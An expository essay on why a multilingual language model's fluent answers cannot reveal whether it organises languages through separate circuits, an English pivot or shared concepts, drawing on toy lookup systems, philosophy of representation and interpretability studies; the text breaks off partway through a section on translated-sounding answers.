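# Why fluent multilingual behaviour cannot identify how a model organises languages internally

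## Three ways a model could organise its languages

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in many human languages. If asked in English how many legs a spider has, such a model will answer "eight". It will answer the French question, "Combien de pattes a une araignée ?", with "huit", and the Chinese question, "蜘蛛有几条腿?", with "八". These answers are all correct, but they don't show how the network produced them. It might store the fact separately for each language. It might convert the French and Chinese questions into English and look the fact up there. Or it might retrieve the fact through an internal code for spiders and legs that belongs to no language.

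Engineers do not choose how a model organises its languages, so we cannot find the answer in its design. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* explains that nobody programs a model like Claude directly. The model learns its own strategies during training, and these are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for each word, which its developers mostly do not understand.

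The training data give some reason to expect each of the three. English made up 89.7% of the training text for Meta's Llama-2 models and Chinese 0.13%, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). With so much English, working in English and translating at both ends would be an efficient way to handle other languages. But most training documents are in a single language, which *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Basirat, 2025) compares to a person speaking one language at home and another at school. This might favour separate machinery for each language. A network could also avoid a great deal of duplication by storing each fact once, in a form it can use for every language.

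Wendler and colleagues worry that a model that works through English internally could bring English grammar and metaphor, or even English habits of reasoning about time, into its answers in other languages. Internal organisation also affects repairs, because fixing a fault in one language will fix it in the others only if they share the faulty part.

### The three organisations

With separate per-language circuits, each language has its own mechanism and its own copy of what the model knows. The picture is of parallel lines that never meet:

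French question → French circuit, French copy of the fact → "huit"

Chinese question → Chinese circuit, Chinese copy of the fact → "八"

A fact that the network learns from English text does nothing for its Chinese. It has to learn the fact again.

A pivot language is one language, usually English, into whose internal code the model translates the others before it does the main computation. There is one copy of the fact, and French takes a longer road to it than English does:

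French question → English code → the fact, in English code → "huit"

English question → the fact, in English code → "eight"

Language-neutral concepts are internal codes for meanings that every language reads into and out of, and that are not the code of any one language. The picture is a wheel, with the concepts at the hub and English as one more spoke:

French question → concepts of spider, leg and number → concept of eight → "huit"

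English question → concepts of spider, leg and number → concept of eight → "eight"

The pivot and the hub both have a single copy of the fact and a middle stretch that all languages pass through, but only the pivot's middle stretch is the code of one particular language. The two are still easy to confuse, because a hub could sit closer to English than to Chinese without being English. Wendler and colleagues propose roughly this for Llama-2, describing a "concept space" with an English bias rather than a model that first translates into English and then starts its computation afresh. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites their work as evidence that models "think" in English, while *LangFIR* (2026) describes an English-aligned concept space and puts it alongside later evidence for concepts independent of language. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), calls the earlier results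 on the English pivot and on shared multilingual structures conflicting, though some of that conflict is probably about terminology.

Real networks can also mix the three. The mixture may vary between layers, the successive stages of the computation. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different blends of languages and found highly similar internal units active across languages, with language-specific processing emerging towards the final layers. The mixture may also vary between tasks, so that a model stores facts about spiders once for all languages but processes French puns separately. And it may depend on which languages are compared. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The mechanisms were partly shared, and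 were more alike between languages that mark agreement on the verb than in comparisons involving a language that does not conjugate. A model may therefore have no single organisation, and the question of how it organises its languages is more likely to have one answer when it specifies the task, the layer and the languages.

### The same question about bilingual people

Linguists first asked this question about people. In *Languages in Contact* (1953), Uriel Weinreich described three ways a bilingual person's words might relate to concepts, now known as coordinate, subordinate and compound bilingualism. *Conceptual Representation in the Bilingual Lexicon and Second Language Vocabulary Learning* (Pavlenko, 2009) recounts his example of the English word "book" and its Russian equivalent "kniga". A coordinate bilingual has a separate concept for each word, which corresponds to separate circuits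 for each language in a model. A subordinate bilingual whose stronger language is English reaches the concept for "kniga" through "book", which corresponds to a pivot language. A compound bilingual has one concept for both words, which corresponds to language-neutral concepts.

Psychologists then spent years looking for differences in behaviour between the types, with little success, partly because the types were not clearly defined. Diller (1970), in *"Compound" and "Coordinate" Bilingualism*, pointed out that the psychologists Susan Ervin and Charles Osgood had used "compound" both for a second language built on top of the first and for two native languages based on some compromise between them. In this report's terms, "compound" covered both a pivot and a language-neutral code.

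The experiments also had problems. Wallace Lambert and his associates at McGill University asked bilinguals to rate words on scales between opposites such as hot and cold, expecting compound bilinguals to rate "house" and "maison" alike and coordinate bilinguals to rate them differently. The compound group did as expected. Coordinate bilinguals who had learned their languages in two cultural settings, such as Paris and Montreal, also did, but those who had learned both in Montreal answered like the compound group. Diller concluded that the ratings reflected people's experience of houses and had little to do with how their languages were organised. Compound bilinguals should also have translated better, but in three of Lambert's four translation experiments they did not. Diller thought the terms were empty. The US National Academies' chapter *Bilingualism and Second-Language Learning* states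 more mildly that researchers essentially abandoned the search because they could not find a way to measure the distinction.

According to Pavlenko, a bilingual speaker's two languages can share a concept for some words but not for others. Russian and English speakers apply "kniga" and "book" to the same objects, so one concept can serve for both words. But French speakers divide the objects that Dutch speakers call "bus", roughly a can, into six categories. Pavlenko therefore asks what is shared and what is separate in a particular concept, rather than whether the whole store of concepts is shared or separate. The same complication applies to models.

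Researchers have since applied the typology to language models. In *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) judged from ChatGPT's answers that it was a mixture of coordinate and subordinate. Basirat examined the insides of other models and found mostly coordinate organisation and little sign of a dominant language. Basirat had an advantage over the psychologists of the 1950s, because researchers can read and change every number inside an open model.

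### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in the following way. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary; Llama-2's has 32,000. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2 model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model and 80 in the largest. Each layer adds something to each list. In simplified form, the step that Wendler and colleagues describe is

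$$h_{i,j} = h_{i,j-1} + u_{i,j}$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $j$, that is, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, and $u_{i,j}$ is what the layer adds. The layer works out $u_{i,j}$ from the previous layer's hidden states for token $i$ and for every token before it, which is how information about "araignée" reaches the end of the question, where the answer has to come out.

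After the last layer, $m$, the model takes the hidden state of the final token, $n$, and multiplies it by a large table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, $U$. This gives every token $t$ in the vocabulary a score $z_t$, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = U h_{n,m}, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Ideally, "huit" has the highest probability. Training adjusts the layers to improve these final probabilities. It does not directly constrain the hidden state after layer 15, which only has to be in a form the later layers can use. Several internal organisations can therefore produce the same answer.

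Single numbers in a hidden state rarely correspond to anything recognisable, so researchers look for features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the hidden states that is active for a recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this text is French" or "this is about spiders". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

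Features make it possible to describe the three organisations more precisely. Separate per-language circuits would have one spider feature for French, one for Chinese and one for English. A language-neutral organisation would have a single spider feature, active in all three languages. A pivot through English would also have a spider feature active in all three, because the model would translate French and Chinese questions into English and then activate its English spider feature. A feature that is active in every language is therefore evidence against separate circuits, at least for spiders, but it does not distinguish a language-neutral organisation from a pivot.

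### Outputs, readouts and interventions

Researchers have three kinds of evidence. The easiest to obtain is the model's outputs. A behavioural signature is a pattern in those outputs that someone takes as a sign of what happens inside the model, and the usual one is an accuracy gap between languages. A model that does worse in Chinese than in English might be losing information when it translates to a pivot, or it might have a separate Chinese circuit that was trained on too little text. Shared circuits can also produce the gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* suggests that words broken into several tokens produce a signal too weak to activate those circuits reliably. Outputs alone cannot show which account is correct, because systems built in all three ways can give identical answers.

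A readout is a method for inferring what a hidden state contains without changing it. One kind is the probe, a small statistical model trained to predict a property, such as the language of the text, from hidden states. Another is the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step directly to a hidden state from, say, layer 20, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which words result. This is possible because hidden states have the same length at every layer.

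Different readouts of the same hidden state can indicate different languages. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared two families of readout on the same hidden states. One family decodes hidden states into words, as the logit lens does, and identifies the language of those words. The other learns which region each language's hidden states tend to occupy, then matches a new hidden state to the region it most resembles. On open-ended prompts, the plain logit lens gave English far more weight in the later layers, while the region-based methods more often indicated the language of the prompt. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Both methods could be working correctly, because a hidden state can lie among the Turkish ones and still decode to an English word. The question "what language is the model using at layer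 20?" therefore has at least two meanings.

An intervention deliberately changes the model's internal states or weights to see how the outputs change. Unlike a readout, it can provide evidence that the model actually uses what a hidden state contains. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher takes a hidden state from the French question about spiders and inserts it into the run on a Chinese question about ants. If the Chinese answer changes from "六" (six) to "八" (eight), the Chinese run could use something the French run had computed, which would be impossible if the two languages had wholly separate circuits. The change doesn't show whether what was transferred was English or language-neutral. Ablation removes or silences a component to see which languages the model then handles worse.

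### Where something is, and whether languages share it

This literature often conflates the question of where something is located in the network with the question of whether several languages use it. Answering one does little to answer the other. A French copy and a Chinese copy of the fact about spiders could be in the same layer, and a single shared copy could be spread over ten layers. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites compatible findings on both questions: some studies trace the choice of output language to neurons (single units of the network) in specific layers, and others find grammar and concepts that are shared across languages.

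Basirat's evidence for coordinate organisation shows how a language label can be mistaken for a separate language space. He measured how much a hidden state reduces uncertainty about the language of the text, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the models BLOOM and mGPT, the figure rose from layer to layer, which he took as a sign that each language has its own space. But under all three organisations, a model that is about to write French has to represent somewhere that the next word should be French. It can represent that label alongside a concept it also uses for Chinese. Basirat also found that nouns, verbs and other word classes form their own clusters inside each language's region. This is better evidence because it concerns something other than the label, but it comes from BLOOM's top layers, where even a model with fully language-neutral concepts would be turning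 them into French words.

A "language-specific" neuron may not be specific to one language. The label usually means only that the neuron is much more active for some languages than for others. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports from earlier studies that around 25% of the neurons active in a Japanese task are also active in Chinese tasks, and that silencing the neurons specific to one of these languages harms performance in the other. Those studies also found similar numbers of language-specific neurons for every language except English, which had significantly fewer. This difference would be explained if the model processes every other language through English as a pivot, or if it uses a language-neutral hub learned mostly from English text.

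## Three toy systems with identical outputs

Three toy systems can each take a word and return its opposite in the same language, using only lookup tables in which each entry turns one item into another. Their vocabulary covers four concepts (small, large, hot and cold) in three languages, which makes twelve words: "small", "large", "hot" and "cold" in English; "petit", "grand", "chaud" and "froid" in French; and 小, 大, 热 and 冷 in Chinese.

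System A has a separate circuit for each language. Each circuit is a table of opposites with four entries, for 12 entries across the three languages.

System B uses English as a pivot and has 20 entries. Eight translate the French and Chinese words into English, four give the opposites in English, and eight translate the answers back. English words go straight to the table of opposites.

System C uses language-neutral concepts. Twelve entries turn words into concept codes, four map each code to its opposite, and twelve turn codes back into words, making 28 in total. The codes are 1 for small, 2 for large, 3 for hot and 4 for cold.

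B and C must also store which language the input was in so that they can answer in it. The counts don't include this stored information.

| Input | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | → large | → large | → 1 → 2 → large |
| large | → small | → small | → 2 → 1 → small |
| hot | → cold | → cold | → 3 → 4 → cold |
| cold | → hot | → hot | → 4 → 3 → hot |
| petit | → grand | → small → large → grand | → 1 → 2 → grand |
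| grand | → petit | → large → small → petit | → 2 → 1 → petit |
| chaud | → froid | → hot → cold → froid | → 3 → 4 → froid |
| froid | → chaud | → cold → hot → chaud | → 4 → 3 → chaud |
| 小 | → 大 | → small → large → 大 | → 1 → 2 → 大 |
| 大 | → 小 | → large → small → 小 | → 2 → 1 → 小 |
| 热 | → 冷 | → hot → cold → 冷 | → 3 → 4 → 冷 |
| 冷 | → 热 | → cold → hot → 热 | → 4 → 3 → 热 |

In every row, the three routes end in the same word. Someone who could only type in words and read the answers could not tell which system was answering, however many times they tried all twelve. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits two or more incompatible accounts equally well.

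### Does economy favour one of them?

For this task A is the smallest system. If training always settled on the smallest arrangement, that would be a reason to expect separate circuits. But the order changes when the systems have more to do. Suppose there are $T$ tasks of this kind, each of which turns any of the twelve words into another word of the same language. For every new task A needs three new tables, while B and C need only one and can reuse their dictionaries. The sizes are

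$$A = 12T, \qquad B = 16 + 4T, \qquad C = 24 + 4T$$

With two tasks, A and B each have 24 entries. With three or more, B is smaller than A (28 entries against 36 at three tasks). C is the same size as A at three tasks and smaller than A at four or more (40 against 48 at four).

The crossover hardly depends on the size of the example. With $n$ concepts and $L$ languages, the sizes are

$$A = nLT, \qquad B = 2n(L-1) + nT, \qquad C = 2nL + nT$$

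so B is smaller than A whenever $T > 2$, for any number of concepts and any number of languages above one. C is smaller than A whenever $T > 2L/(L-1)$, a threshold that is 4 for two languages and falls towards 2 as the number of languages grows. A large language model does far more than four things with its vocabulary, so on this count a shared store looks likely.

That argument is reasonable, but none of it is based on the outputs. It assumes that many tasks can use the same dictionaries, and that training finds the arrangement with the fewest entries. The second assumption is open to doubt because engineers fix the number of weights before training, so a network with spare capacity may lose little by storing a second or third copy of a table.

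Counting entries is also only one way to measure economy. Another is counting steps, and by that measure A is the most economical at any scale, because it needs one lookup per answer. C needs three, and B needs one for English and three for the other languages. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, describes the same conflict in a psychological dispute over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Parsimony favoured a single propositional code, because one set of laws would cover both what people see and what they read. Efficiency favoured several codes, and Anderson found that argument compelling. His example was the programming language LISP, which originally stored everything in lists. Its later version INTERLISP added arrays and strings,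 because lists could hold the same information but were much less efficient to process. By analogy, a mind that deals with scenes, sequences of words and abstract statements would do best with a special code for each.

Anderson also thought that considerations like these might show whether there is one code or several, but not what kind of code any of them is. Counting entries has a similar limit here. With ten tasks, A has 120 entries, B has 56 and C has 64. The count clearly separates A from the others, but B and C differ by only eight entries however many tasks they perform.

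### Changing the systems from inside

Suppose a researcher first edits one table entry that English uses, so that the opposite of "small" becomes "cold". In A, this entry belongs to the English table, so "small" now gives "cold", but "petit" still gives "grand" and 小 still gives 大. In B, French and Chinese questions pass through the same entry, so "petit" becomes "small", then "cold", then "froid", and 小 gives 冷. In C, the edited entry now leads from code 1 to code 4 and, as in B, all three languages give the wrong answer.

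The edit does not separate B from C. To do that, she can delete every entry that contains an English word. English stops working in all three systems, so only their French and Chinese answers can distinguish them. A loses the four entries of its English table, and C loses the eight entries that connect English words to concept codes, but both still answer correctly in French and Chinese. B fails in both languages because each of its tables has English on at least one side, so it loses all 20 of its entries.

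Finally, she can delete the French output words. In A, B and C, French answers disappear and the other two languages are unaffected, so this result alone is not evidence that French has separate machinery.

| Intervention | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the opposite of "small" | Changes English only | Changes all three languages | Changes all three languages |
| Delete the English codes | French and Chinese still work | French and Chinese fail | French and Chinese still work |
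| Delete the French output words | Only French fails | Only French fails | Only French fails |

The edit and the deletion of the English codes are enough to identify the system. If the edit changes only English and French still works after the deletion, the system is A. If the edit changes every language, the system is B when the deletion breaks French and C when it does not. If the edit changes only English but the deletion breaks French, none of the three systems fits, and the list of candidates was wrong. The two tests can identify the right system only if it is on the list, and in real networks several explanations can fit the same intervention results.

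### Where the pivot and the neutral code nearly merge

Deleting the English codes requires knowing which codes are English. The codes come labelled in the toy systems, but in a network they are lists of numbers, and a researcher has to work out the labels.

If we replace the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in C with "small", "large", "hot" and "cold", its concept table becomes identical to B's English table, and its French and Chinese dictionaries become identical to B's. The only remaining difference is that C has eight extra entries, which turn the English input "small" into the internal code "small" and back again, and do the same for the other three words. This is why C has 28 entries and B has 20. When English words match concepts one to one, B and C therefore differ only in their labels and in whether English words use the shared code directly or go through a dictionary, as French and Chinese words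 do.

This makes it easy to delete the wrong thing. Suppose the researcher studying C notices that codes 1 to 4 are active whenever English words come in, and concludes that they represent English. When she deletes them, the system fails in French and Chinese, so she thinks she has found a pivot. A proper test would require her to find something that English uses and French does not, and delete only that.

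B and C differ more where English words do not match the concepts. Chinese has two words for "short": 矮, used of a person's height, whose opposite is 高 (tall), and 短, used of length, whose opposite is 长 (long). If B translates both as "short", its English table can give only one opposite for them. If that opposite is "long", B wrongly gives 长 as the opposite of 矮. C can give the two words separate codes and get both right. The animal and sports equipment meanings of "bat" allow a similar test. Chinese also has separate everyday words for an elder brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟), where English usually just uses "brother". A pivot that translated both as "brother" would lose the information needed to choose between them when translating back into Chinese.

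But a system that handles 矮 correctly could still be a pivot. It could have one English code for "short in height" and another for "short in length", and a model needs some such distinction anyway to give good answers in English. Each such split makes the internal English more fine-grained than English vocabulary. If the system had a separate code for every distinction that any of the languages draws, there would be little reason to call its internal code English, apart from its history and the fact that English words would need no conversion.

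### Anderson's argument about mental images

Anderson's general argument rests on repairs like this one. A claim about how a mind represents something predicts behaviour only when combined with a claim about the processes that use the representation, and a change in those processes can compensate for a change in the representation.

The proof is short. Let $E$ be the process that encodes a stimulus $S$ as an internal state, $G$ the process that turns one internal state into another, and $D$ the process that decodes a state into a response. A rival theory has different internal states and its own encoding, $E^*$. Let $f$ be a function that converts each state in the original theory into the corresponding state in the rival, so that $E^*(S) = f(E(S))$. The rival can then use the processes

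$$G^* = f \circ G \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

which convert its state back into the original form, do what the original theory does, and, in the case of $G^*$, convert the result forward again. The conversions cancel out:

$$D^*(G^*(E^*(S))) = D(G(E(S)))$$

The rival therefore gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. This requires $f$ to be one-to-one and have a computable inverse, so that the rival keeps every distinction the original makes.

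The toy systems meet this condition. After reading "petit", C is in the state "code 1, French", while A is in the state "petit". C's twelve combinations of code and language match A's twelve words, as do B's combinations of English word and language. The condition fails once B turns both 矮 and 短 into "short", because no function can then recover which of the two words B read.

Anderson extended the argument to response times, because the rival theory can go through a matching step for every step of the original. He illustrated this with an experiment by Cooper and Shepard (1973), in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. In one model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright. In the other, it holds a list of propositions about the letter's lines and changes the listed angle by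 the same small amount at each step. Both models need the same number of steps, and that number is higher for letters further from upright. The general proof requires the rival to make its conversions quickly enough to keep pace with the original, and Anderson thought too little was known about the brain to rule out conversions that fast.

Hayes-Roth objected in a published reply, *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he listed was the belief that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of competing theories. He also held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. The case of 矮 shows how that could happen, because a pivot that merges the two kinds of "short" makes a mistake that a neutral code can avoid. But the mistake is evidence only against pivots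 with codes that coarse, since a pivot with finer codes would not make it. Anderson accepted that behaviour can refute a particular pairing of representation and processes, along with everything equivalent to it, but he denied that behaviour could settle the choice between pictures and propositions in general.

Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data, though he did not expect any soon. The main physiological evidence offered for mental pictures was that the right half of the brain seemed better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. Anderson replied that the brain could store propositions about visual matters on the right and those about verbal matters on the left. The difference between the halves would then show where the brain stores information without showing what form that information takes.

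### Rules that fit and rules that guide

A few years earlier, Quine (1970) had raised a similar problem about grammar in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. He imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one based on Latin and the other a streamlined modern system. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's behaviour, meaning that they describe it correctly. But each grammar guides only the half who were taught it, because a grammar guides behaviour only if it helps cause it.

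Quine was criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers unconsciously follow one set of rules rather than another that allows the same sentences. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it, since speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable could not. The evidence might be that speakers accept some transformations or inferences and reject others. If one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC, linguists cannot settle the matter by asking a speaker which division is real, because they have no test for what "real" means here. Asking a language model whether it translates into English before it answers would be just as unhelpful.

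Appealing to simplicity does not solve the problem either. Quine observed that if only one manageable grammar existed, linguists could adopt it without claiming anything about what speakers have in mind. Such a claim has content only because there are rival grammars of comparable simplicity.

All three toy systems fit the twelve answers, but only the one whose tables produce the answers guides them in the causal sense. Quine's full definition of guidance also required the speaker to be able to state the rule. When researchers can access a system's internals, the edit and the deletion provide the kind of evidence Quine found missing.

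### Learning, loss and revision

Gareth Evans, in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), suggested evidence that does not require looking inside the system. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out Evans's example, a language with ten names and ten predicates such as "is bald". Combining each name with each predicate gives 100 sentences. One theory of what a speaker understands lists the meanings of all 100. Another has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them. For each sentence, both theories give the same meaning.

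Evans thought the two theories differed about causes. If the list is right, the speaker has 100 separate internal states, one for each sentence. On the other theory there are only 20, and each plays a part in understanding ten sentences. This should affect how people learn and lose the language. A speaker with 20 states can understand a new sentence at once if its name and predicate are familiar from other sentences. And if illness or forgetting leaves the speaker unable to understand one sentence, they should tend to lose others with the same name or predicate too.

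Likewise, if a damaged system can no longer give the opposite of "small", and has also lost the opposites of "petit" and 小, it probably had one entry that all three languages used. However, the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case, devised by the philosopher Martin Davies, in which this inference fails. A speaker has memorised the list of 100 meanings and stores it in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells need two types of nutrient, and when the supply fails, the speaker loses whole groups of sentences together, as if they had forgotten a name or a predicate. The pattern of loss suggests that the speaker uses the 21 axioms, but they have only the list. System A could mislead a researcher in the same way if its three entries for "small" were stored side by side and a single fault destroyed them all.

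Davies responded by looking at revision as well as loss, asking what else changes when one piece of a speaker's knowledge changes. The edit to the opposite of "small" is a test of this kind, and it avoids the problem with the nutrients because giving one of three neighbouring entries a new value does not affect the other two. According to the blog post, revision is probably not immune to tricks either. For example, a version of A that copied every change in the English table into the French and Chinese tables would respond to the edit exactly as C does. This is less of a worry with a transformer, because its weights don't ordinarily change while it answers a question, so a change that a researcher makes to one stored copy stays in that copy.

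Wright objected to Evans on different grounds. He argued that a defender of the list could add that a single state in the speaker is involved in every sentence containing a given name. The list would then predict the same pattern of learning and loss. So the pattern is evidence about which abilities share a cause, but not about whether that cause represents the meaning of a name. Likewise, the edit in the toy systems shows that three languages depend on one entry, but not whether that entry concerns the concept of smallness or the English word "small". Wright also disagreed with Evans's view that a satisfactory account of the physiology would be decisive, because he thought that patterns of learning and loss would determine which physiological account to accept.

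### Errors and response times

Errors and response times are behaviour too, and the toy systems give identical outputs partly because they never make mistakes. A fair objection is that real systems do make mistakes, which might reveal how they work.

Suppose each lookup fails independently 2% of the time, and one failure makes the answer wrong. A needs one lookup per answer, so it is wrong 2% of the time in every language. C needs three, so it is wrong $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 5.9%, of the time in every language. B is wrong 2% of the time in English and 5.9% of the time in French and Chinese. If a researcher found error rates of 2% in English and 5.9% in the other two, she would have some reason to favour B.

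But this depends on the assumption that all lookups are equally reliable. If A had learned its French and Chinese tables from less text, those tables might fail 5.9% of the time, and A would then predict exactly the same error rates as B. The effect on the odds follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{gap})}{P(A \mid \text{gap})} = \frac{P(\text{gap} \mid B)}{P(\text{gap} \mid A)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

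The accuracy gap raises the odds of B only to the extent that the gap is more likely under B than under A. If all lookups are equally reliable and the researcher has asked enough questions, the first fraction on the right is large. If A has weaker French and Chinese tables, that fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

Response times can't reliably distinguish the systems either. B takes three steps to answer in French and one in English, but a slow French table in A would produce the same delay. Response times are even less informative for transformers. An ordinary transformer passes every token through every layer, so producing a token takes about the same time in French as in English, however the model organises its languages. A French answer takes longer mainly when it contains more tokens.

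The content of a mistake can reveal more than its frequency. If a system gives "cold" as the opposite of "small", "froid" as the opposite of "petit" and 冷 as the opposite of 小, one faulty shared entry would explain all three errors, whereas A would need the same fault in three separate tables. That would be unlikely if the tables had been learned independently, but expected if the French and Chinese training texts were translations of an English text that contained the mistake.

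## Inferring the organisation from answers, style and translation scores

Zhang and colleagues tried to work out how ChatGPT organises its languages from its answers alone. They tested the 2023 version, which ran on GPT-3.5, through its public website, so they could not see its hidden states. They used three labels from research on bilingual people, which were coordinate (separate circuits), subordinate (a pivot) and compound (language-neutral concepts). They used a short flowchart to conclude that ChatGPT was a mixture of coordinate and subordinate.

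The flowchart relies on a distinction between two kinds of task. Arithmetic is "translation-equivariant", because the right answer is the same whatever language the question is in. If $f$ solves the task and $g$ translates, it makes no difference which comes first:

$$g(f(x)) = f(g(x))$$

Spotting a pun is "translation-variant", because translating a pun usually destroys it. Writing a cover letter is too, because languages have different conventions for letters.

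A model that gives consistent results in every language on equivariant tasks counts as compound. If the results differ, the researcher turns to variant tasks. A subordinate model would do all its work in English, so its outputs in different languages should resemble one another, while those of a coordinate model should differ.

Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT translate English questions into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, then asked it each version in a separate session. They also asked it to explain its answers, translated the explanations back into English and compared them with the ones it gave in English, using BERT, an older language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Two texts with similar lists get a score close to 1.

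The flowchart can misclassify all three organisations:

| Actual organisation | Circumstances | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits | Every circuit learned the same material equally well | Compound |
| Pivot | The model translates accurately in both directions | Compound |
| Language-neutral concepts | The model reads Chinese less reliably than English, but writes similar letters in both | Subordinate |

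The third error matters most for ChatGPT. If toy system C's Chinese dictionary had more faults than its English one, the system would make more mistakes in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues took such uneven accuracy as evidence against a compound organisation, and so ruled out language-neutral concepts at the first step.

### Lower accuracy outside English

The samples were small: 50 questions each for mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Zhang and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question five times and kept the most frequent answer. In mathematics, ChatGPT scored 0.90 in English and over 10% lower on average in the other languages. The other results were:

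| Task | English | French | German | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

On 50 questions, scores of 0.68 in English and 0.58 in French mean 34 and 29 right answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between English and Chinese on factual questions, 48 right answers against 34, is too large for that. Bad translations of the questions are one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues checked all 50 Chinese mathematics questions and found no errors, but the answers to the factual questions were names of cities and celebrities, which are harder to put into Chinese characters.

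As explained earlier, even a real gap could come from a pivot, separate circuits or language-neutral concepts. Later research on other models has found problems both in understanding the question and in producing the answer.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, studied models that write out long intermediate steps before answering. One model, Qwen3-4B, solved 96.5% of a set of easier mathematics problems in English but only 29.3% in Swahili. When the researchers placed a correct English translation of the problem at the start of the model's reasoning, the Swahili figure rose to 88.0%. Most of the gap therefore came from misreading the question. This doesn't rule out separate circuits for each language, because an English circuit could have solved the translated problems.

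Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, found that models often fail to translate a word into the target language after reaching the right answer in another language. They asked two models to translate 400 words between 108 pairs of languages and used the logit lens to look for correct answers in earlier layers. A model might have the right word in Spanish or English at an earlier layer and then fail to produce it in Marathi. Such failures made up more than half of all errors for 78% of language pairs in Llama-3.1 and 65% in Aya-23. Only 48.5% of the correct intermediate words in Llama-3.1 and 30.7% in Aya-23 were in English, so even by this measure the models were not simply working in English and translating at the end.

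Agreement between languages is no more decisive than a gap, since separate copies of a fact would agree if each copy were correct.

### Better results from English prompts

A model's answers may also improve when the user, or the model itself, switches to English. An English pivot would produce this improvement, but so would a better-trained English circuit or a hub that processes English more reliably than other languages.

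The size of the improvement also depends on training. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, trained pairs of models on the same questions and answers in five languages. One model in each pair learned to write its reasoning in the language of the question, and the other in English. With about 10 billion tokens of training text for each model, the models that reasoned in English scored only 1.9 points higher in Spanish and 3.5 points higher in Swahili, with the other languages in between. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the advantage was 5 to 7 points in four of the languages and 12 in Swahili. An earlier study with much less training data found an average advantage of about 19 points across nine languages. If the advantage came from a fixed English core, more training in other languages would probably not shrink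 it this much.

Models sometimes do worse when they reason or are prompted in English. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a word problem in which someone sends two letters to each of several people. A model reasoning in English mistranslated this as two letters in total and got the wrong answer, but reasoning in the original language gave the right one. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) compared standing instructions in English with instructions in the language of the question, across three models and three benchmarks, and found that the English instructions gave slightly worse results. On questions that depend on local culture, *CulturALL* (2026) reports 36.40% accuracy with English prompts, 8.08% lower than with the original prompts.

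That last result is compatible with a pivot. A model that turns every question into English internally also stores the language of the question, which it could use as a clue. For example, a question in Chinese about what to bring to a wedding suggests a wedding in China. Translating the question into English beforehand removes that clue, so it could make the answer worse even if the model uses a pivot.

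When models write their reasoning in English, the pivot is visible in the text. Kang and colleagues found that this reasoning was more accurate for languages the models translated well into English, with a correlation of 0.951 across ten languages and five models. This is good evidence about the written steps, but it does not show which internal code the layers use to produce each word in them.

### Answers that sound translated

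Zhang and colleagues expected a subordinate model to write like a translator, and ChatGPT's Chinese cover letters read that way. One described the applicant as 狂热的户外运动爱好者, a literal and unnatural translation of "avid outdoor enthusiast". Of 250 Chinese letters, 54% ended with 诚挚地 ("sincerely"), and only two used the proper Chinese sign-off, 此致敬礼.

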